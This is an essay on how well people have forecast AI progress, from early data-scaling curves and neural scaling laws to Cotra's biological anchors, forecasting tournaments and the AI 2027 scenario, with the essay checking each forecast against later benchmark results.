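Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker. Before designing cleverer methods, they tested the existing ones with much more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) deals with words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The program is given a sentence with the word hidden and has to choose the right one. As in next-word prediction, the correct answer is already in the text.

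Banko and Brill trained four simple learning programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, about a thousand times as many as anyone had used for this task. Average accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words. As the text grew from a million words to a billion, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between".

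Clever techniques helped less as the amount of training text grew. Combining three of the programs by vote improved accuracy with small training sets but lowered it with the largest. The researchers also used the programs to label extra text, and accuracy rose at first and then declined.

Machine translation produced a more famous curve. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed translation quality improving each time the training text doubled. One of them was in the audience and remembers established academics panicking about their grant applications.

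In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) explained how Google had done it. Their language model was a table of how often short word sequences appeared in text, and the translation system used it to favor wordings that were common in English. They built the table from up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and it held up to 300 billion sequences. When a five-word sequence was missing, the program looked up a shorter one and applied a penalty. They called this method Stupid Backoff, and with enough text it worked nearly as well as the best method available.

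*Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012) reports that, in the Google result, quality rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the paper's own experiments, the slope depended on where the test documents came from. Each doubling of the Chinese–English training data added about 2.1 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, when the test documents came from the same source as the training data, and about 0.6 when they came from elsewhere.

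A forecaster could have extrapolated this curve in 2010, but the result would have been misleading. Ten more doublings from 2 trillion tokens would have required about 2,000 trillion and, at 0.6 points each, added only six points. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what Google had used in 2007. The difference was in how the model used its text. Google's table covered five words at a time, while GPT-3 could take account of about 2,000 tokens and stored what it learned in 175 billion weights.

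The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira came close to seeing this in March 2009. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, they argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They noted that some tasks seem to have a threshold in the amount of data they need. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands to choose from and quite well with millions. They recommended learning from unlabelled text, and thought a trillion words could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

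But Halevy and colleagues expected the model to consist mostly of memorised word sequences. They warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary language are hard to learn or check and tend to lose information. Neural language models rely on such representations. So in 2009 Norvig, who was later torn over Kurzweil's forecasts, was right about the data but wrong about the kind of model that would make the most of it.

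Nobody in this group inferred that a good enough word predictor would answer questions, write essays or program. Saphra and colleagues point out that language models of that era were usually components of translators and speech recognisers, and rarely products in their own right. Engineers therefore judged them by how much they improved translation or speech recognition.

A curve for one method also can't predict how its replacement will perform. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles compared neural translation with the older phrase tables in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). With about 0.4 million words of English–Spanish training text, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the phrase tables 16.4. By 24 million words the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. A comparison using only a small amount of text would have favored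 the method that did worse with more. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats such reversals as a general pattern.

### From learning curves to scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu systematically measured how the error of neural networks changes with the amount of training data. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the available data. In each field, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs reduced the error but hardly changed the exponent.

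Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this to computation and network size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. For computation, the law has the form

$$L = aC^{-b}$$

Here *L* is the average error in predicting the next token, *C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to models they already trained. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, so a laboratory can train several small models, fit a line to their errors and extend it to predict the error of a larger model before building it.

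Kaplan and colleagues found that *b* was about 0.05. The effect of ten times the computation is then

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$$

which means that the error falls by about 11%. Halving it would take 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computation.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives the line as *L* = 2.57 × *C*<sup>−0.048</sup>, where *L* is the error and *C* is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. For the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3, the formula gives an error of 1.73, very close to what the model achieved. That error corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among *e*<sup>1.73</sup>, or about 5.6, equally likely tokens. Ten times the computation would reduce that number to about 4.7.

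This part of the jump could be calculated, but not everyone who followed the subject closely believed the calculation. Gwern Branwen admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had expected scaling further to become hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters, because other large models seemed to show the scaling curves bending. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its curve stayed nearly straight.

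The law was only a fitted formula, and part of it was wrong. It implied that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger networks and little on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training computation because it learned from over four times as much text.

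In May 2022, Gwern Branwen predicted from this correction that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would remain the largest dense network, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, fits the prediction. But several leading companies have stopped publishing the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't fully check the prediction.

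Nobody could have done these calculations in 2010. A forecaster could have guessed the shape of the law from the translation curves, but finding *a* and *b* required a series of neural language models of different sizes, and hardly anyone was training even one. The digit-reading networks that Cireşan and his colleagues built that year give an exponent of about 0.15 for the number of weights. But that figure is based on a small number of misread digits, and reading digits has little bearing on prose.

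### Twenty steps in a row

Even a perfect forecast of *L* doesn't show when a model will gain an ability, because people care about whole tasks. A program with one wrong line may not run. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 are right |
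|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 is a moderate improvement, but for a task with 20 steps it raises the rate of complete success from about 1% to 36%. Someone who tests only complete answers will see a useless model followed by a fairly useful one. For a task with 100 steps, a model with 0.95 accuracy succeeds less than 1% of the time, and the success rate rises sharply only later, as accuracy approaches 0.99.

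To predict when the leap would come, a forecaster would need to know how *p* depends on *L*, and the scaling law doesn't give that. If the error on each step fell no faster than the average error, reducing it from 20% to 5% would take 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, times the computation. Models have acquired many skills with far smaller increases. A model can acquire a skill while *L* barely changes, as with the sums in Hutter's Wikipedia file.

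The law also plots performance against computation rather than time, so predicting a date requires forecasting how much companies will spend. Saphra and colleagues note that the computation used to train large models has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than chips improve. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase in a decade, while doubling every ten months gives an increase of about 4,000-fold. A forecaster in 2010 who relied on chip prices alone would have missed most of the growth.

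### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. The smaller versions of GPT-3 did very badly at it, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, they jumped only at 68 billion. Another example was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where only the largest version of PaLM did better than chance.

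Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seemed to appear suddenly because of how the tests were scored. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exactly correct answer, and the other gave credit only when the model rated the right option highest. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

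Wei replied on his blog that exact marking is often appropriate, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found some evidence that marking does not explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they reported that models scored no better than chance on some tests until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules.

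Schaeffer and his colleagues have the better explanation for arithmetic, where the digits of the answer behave much like the 20 steps above. But their finding helps a forecaster only if somebody has already chosen a smooth measure and tried it on small models. Many of GPT-3's abilities had no such measure. Branwen observes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's scores on the standard language tests would not lead anyone to expect its jokes and poems. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly, and few people had thought to plot that ability.

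### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

According to its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error during development, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It used a scaling law with an added constant for the part of the text that no model can predict. To make sure that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers, OpenAI measured the error on internal computer code that it had kept out of the training data.

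OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, predicting its success on most of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average negative logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself. In the 20-step example, the success rate *p*<sup>20</sup> rises suddenly from 1% to 36%, but its negative logarithm, −ln(*p*<sup>20</sup>) = −20 ln *p*, falls gradually from 4.5 to 1.0.

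The method works only on exercises that small models solve at least occasionally, because it takes the logarithm of the success rate, which is infinite at zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except mainly for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

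Extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change on a test called Hindsight Neglect. A typical question describes somebody who takes a bad bet and happens to win, and the model has to say whether the decision was right. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they based their answers on the result of the bet. GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

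OpenAI had no formula for predicting public demand either. Gwern Branwen argues that nobody inside or outside the company realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would become, partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. He thinks the breakthrough might just as easily not have come until GPT-4.

### Forecasting tasks in 2025 and 2026

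Researchers now often predict task scores in two stages. They first estimate a model's error on the correct answers to a test, then use a second curve to turn that error into a score. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), predicting the scores of two large models from small models that used only 1% as much computation. The forecasts were within two percentage points for both large models on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

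Success like this may be less common than individual papers suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has its own scaling curves. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues described them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of graphics-card time. The success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shape, rising quickly and then levelling off. They could predict the later part of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part. This method forecasts success directly,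 but only on problems similar to those the model practised.

Forecasts across different companies' models are rougher, because the methods change from one model to the next. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Govind Pimpale and colleagues in February 2025, extrapolated from published results to predict that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about six points too high.

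METR bases its forecasts on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, found that the length of software task that models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024. The best model tested could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Fourteen months later, the record at that success rate was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about three times the one hour that doubling every seven months would have given. The trend correctly predicted steady growth but underestimated its pace, although the comparison is approximate because METR had changed some of its tasks in between.

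### Cotra's date from biology

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of computation to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then forecast how quickly better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets would bring that amount within reach.

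She based the first estimate on several biological comparisons. Her middle guess for the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. A person of about 30 has lived for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so learning at a human rate would take about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history had performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

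Cotra gave the lifetime figure a weight of only 5% and the evolutionary one 10%. She put most of the weight, 65%, on neural networks that use about as much computation as a brain and need as much training as machine-learning trends suggested. The amount of training depended on how long the system had to act before getting feedback on its performance, so training would require far more computation if feedback took months instead of seconds.

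For the rest of the calculation, she assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the cost of the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of US GDP. The calculation gave a 50% chance by about 2050.

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier, to 2040. Progress had been somewhat faster than she expected, but much of the change came from reconsidering what was necessary, and none of it came from new measurements of the brain. She now thought that a system able to automate AI research might be enough, and that feedback comes quickly in programming.

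Yudkowsky objected that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what a very different machine needs, and this objection applies to all her comparisons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he used the model mainly to judge how late transformative AI was likely to be. He thought large networks and enormous amounts of training would probably suffice eventually, even if nobody found a cleverer method.

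That is a reasonable defence of the model as a rough limit on how late such a system could come. The limit isn't strict, because even the evolutionary figure counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems and leaves out what it would take to simulate the world they lived in. The defence also doesn't support 2050 as a best guess, because the model sets no corresponding limit on how early such a system could come.

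Several of the inputs can now be checked. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost nearly $500 million. Cotra's budget forecast was therefore within a factor of about two. The lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> was far too low, since companies have exceeded it by a factor of several hundred without so far causing economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's model gave that figure a weight of only 5%, so this result is not very surprising.

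Her assumption about methods has fared worst. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That rate applies to predicting text, and progress towards transformative AI may be slower.

A simplified version of her model shows how much this matters. Suppose the necessary training run was out of reach by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> in 2025, which is about 27 doublings. If methods improve every two and a half years, the three trends add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, and the run comes within reach in about 2045. If methods improve every eight months, the total is 2.4 doublings a year and the date is about 2036. Changing the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor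 of ten would move the 2045 date by less than three years.

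## Forecasting tournaments and scored scenarios since 2021

Cotra's forecast may take decades to resolve. In forecasting tournaments, people predict things that can be checked within a year or two, such as the best score on a particular test, and the organisers set the questions and scoring rules before anyone answers. The method has a good record in other fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015, some people and methods did much better than the rest.

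The tournaments described here began too late to test what anyone foresaw in 2010. The earliest started 15 months before ChatGPT's release, when GPT-3 was a year old and still unknown to most of the public.

### A mathematics test nobody could pass

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four tests. He discussed the outcome in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Sixty to seventy people took part through Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests. For each test, they gave a probability distribution for the record score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Prizes totaled $5,000 per test.

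One of the tests, MATH, contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the program has to produce an answer rather than choose one. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored about 90%. The best program in 2021 scored 6.9%. Another test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. The remaining two are vision tests, one on recognising actions in short videos and the other on labelling tiny photographs altered slightly to fool the program.

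Specialists did not expect AI to do well on MATH soon. Clark (2021), in issue 240 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, called it an area "where just scaling things up doesn't help". Steinhardt and the test's other creators had estimated that, if accuracy kept growing with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt was amazed that Hypermind's forecasters expected accuracy to reach 52% by 2025.

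| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. But progress on both MATH and MMLU depends on language models, so forecasters were likely to be surprised by both together, which makes the two misses somewhat weaker evidence that the ranges were too narrow. Progress on the altered photographs was slower than expected.

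The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic.

Google made Minerva by further training its 540-billion-parameter PaLM on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. Minerva wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave the answer it reached most often. Google reported that even a smaller version, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4%. The earlier estimate that a model would need 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to score 40% was so far off because it extrapolated from one way of using language models, and Google used them differently.

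### Steinhardt's account of the miss

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply been bad at forecasting. Prizes averaged about $20 per question, too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be. Many professional forecasters also know more about elections and wars than about language models.

Steinhardt didn't think these excuses were enough. Eli Lifland, a successful forecaster with a particular interest in AI, had published his own forecasts, which were also far too low on MATH. Lifland thought that better software might have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026 using any distribution they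 liked. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt admitted that he would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd, and he suspected the same of the typical machine-learning researcher. That is plausible, but nobody can check it because the researchers hadn't registered any forecasts.

One of his readers had a more useful explanation, which was that hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH by 2021, so low scores were weak evidence that the test was hard. On LAMBADA, an earlier test in which a program guesses the last word of a passage, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who had looked up several such histories could have kept a low central estimate for MATH and still given a score of 80% a probability of a few percent.

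In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for summer 2023. By that summer, the record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out before they finished that combining two existing models would probably give about 74%.

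He had made his MATH forecast by listing possible improvements and guessing how many points each would add, such as a few for better prompts and about five for more training on mathematics. Most of these improvements happened in some form. But he had forgotten that companies usually also train a bigger model on more text, and that a new record-holder can be worse in some respects than the old one, as when Minerva was beaten by a system that had trained on far less mathematics.

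People were still arguing about the rules in the second year. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run programs had scored 84.3% on MATH. One of the test's creators objected that math competitions don't allow calculators, since many of the problems become easy for anyone who can try a thousand numbers. Others couldn't find that restriction in Metaculus's question.

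Secrecy also often prevents the people best placed to forecast a benchmark result from doing so. One participant sat out the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Two rounds are not enough to show that crowds always underestimate AI progress. In a later study of Metaculus's AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy cites an analysis of 64 questions that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was.

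### A tournament that closed 30 days before ChatGPT

The largest of these contests was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and epidemics. They could win money both for accuracy and for persuading other people. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

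By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2025 accuracy report, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
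|---|---|---|
| Record score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Record score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Record score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had started even lower, giving only a 5% chance in the tournament's first stage to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts once they took this result into account, but not by enough.

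In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, but their Brier penalty was only slightly smaller, at (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, compared with 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25.

They were also an unusual set of experts. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about advanced AI. Specialists who spend months debating existential risk may well expect more from AI than colleagues who don't.

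### Why the two groups tied

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions help explain the tie. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer because they expected less. They also expected less progress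 than the experts in AI, which made their AI forecasts less accurate. This looks more like general caution than a specific failure to anticipate language models, and in most fields such caution improves forecasts.

Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely disasters that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favored these rules. The no-change rule would have done very badly at forecasting scores on a test like MATH, so a forecaster needs some idea in advance of whether the rule suits the question.

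The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels out individual mistakes, but if nearly everyone expects too little from language models, the median will too.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views to trust. The median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. But accuracy on short-run questions, such as those about MATH, had almost no correlation with views on long-run risks.

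The participants' dates for powerful AI are difficult to use. The superforecasters gave 2060 as their median date for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The AI experts gave 2046, but there were only nine of them. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

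### Panels and yearly surveys, 2025–2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts made the same kind of mistake in late 2025. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

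The experts' forecasts were too low, but the percentages make the error look larger than it was because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The 33% score, which seems like five years' progress in a few weeks, means five problems solved. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

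Answers to vaguer questions can be mistaken for probabilities. To forecast the general speed of AI progress by 2030, panel members estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description. The institute first presented these shares as the scenarios' probabilities, then corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader objected. A person can be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the fastest scenario without thinking that scenario has a 25% chance of coming true.

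Forecasters did much better in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) recounts. OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through, so the later respondents knew more than the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

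| Test | At the start | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

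The respondents were an unusual group. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, using the 2016 survey's definition, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even so, their forecasts were too high on only one test, about right on two and too low on two. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

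Faulty questions now look like a good explanation for the overshoot on SWE-bench Verified, although Epoch AI had found the overshoot puzzling and doubted that explanation. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that hasn't seen the answers could score at most roughly 84%.

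The most successful forecasters soon made new errors. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published predictions for the coming year in January 2026. Her prediction for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal that year. After a wave of new theorems she decided that this prediction had failed too, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

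The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest run of yearly predictions among the sources covered here. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Whether that 48% success rate is good depends on how likely the predictions were when they were made, and a count of hits without probabilities can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

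### Kokotajlo's history of the near future

A scenario is a forecast written as a story in which each development leads to the next. In August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the most plausible history he could of the next five years, one year at a time.

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022, the big companies fine-tune large transformers to answer questions and chat. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals think them shallow. In 2023 the hype is enormous, investors pour money into applications that mostly don't work yet, and commentators argue bitterly about whether the models have common sense. Kokotajlo wrote this excellent description of what happened more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the five claims that make up the boom, he correctly predicted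 the date, the method and the most conspicuous ability.

His predictions for the later years are less accurate. He expected the excitement to fade in 2024, as companies stopped building larger models and chatbots ran out of new users, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in the year to December 2024. He thought the largest training runs would level off at about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and xAI used about ten times as many for Grok 4 in 2025. He predicted that AI would reach expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing it better than most people by November 2022. He expected useful assistants in 2026, after developers combined language models with the skills of game-playing systems. Useful assistants did arrive, but their abilities came more from training on mathematics and programming than from games.

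His predictions were weakest on mass use. He thought people would pay for chatbots mainly because they were entertaining. The day after publishing, he added that he had just learned chatbots in China already had ten million users.

Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the events in his story, so nobody can give it a Brier score. A detailed story is also almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right about one time in nine. A fair reader therefore has to judge how many of the details came true and how surprising they were. People also remember this scenario because its predictions turned out well, while other scenarios from 2021 have been forgotten.

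### AI 2027, marked by its authors

That objection doesn't apply to his next scenario, *AI 2027*, which became famous long before anyone could check it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company does, while being much faster and cheaper. After that, AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people.

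The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In May 2025 Lifland revised his model after criticism and moved his dates later again, though he still saw a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027.

Early in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the 65% pace held throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. This projection is crude because the scenario's pace depends on AI helping with the research, so a delay in that help would slow everything after it.

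The scenario's individual predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the record was 80.9% at the end of the year. The benchmark's faulty tests make this miss look worse than it was. The scenario also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, which agents reached late but had passed by December.

The best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress, while the superforecasters of 2022 greatly underestimated it. The two errors aren't equally informative, because *AI 2027* had only nine months of results when its authors graded it, and they graded it themselves. To their credit, they published an unflattering figure.

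Their dates have since moved slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). It forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Only the company's managers could say whether an AI had met this definition, and they may never face that choice.

### From test scores to products

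Forecasters like predicting test scores because anyone can check them. The AI Digest survey also included questions about AI's effects on the world, and respondents did noticeably worse on those than on test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

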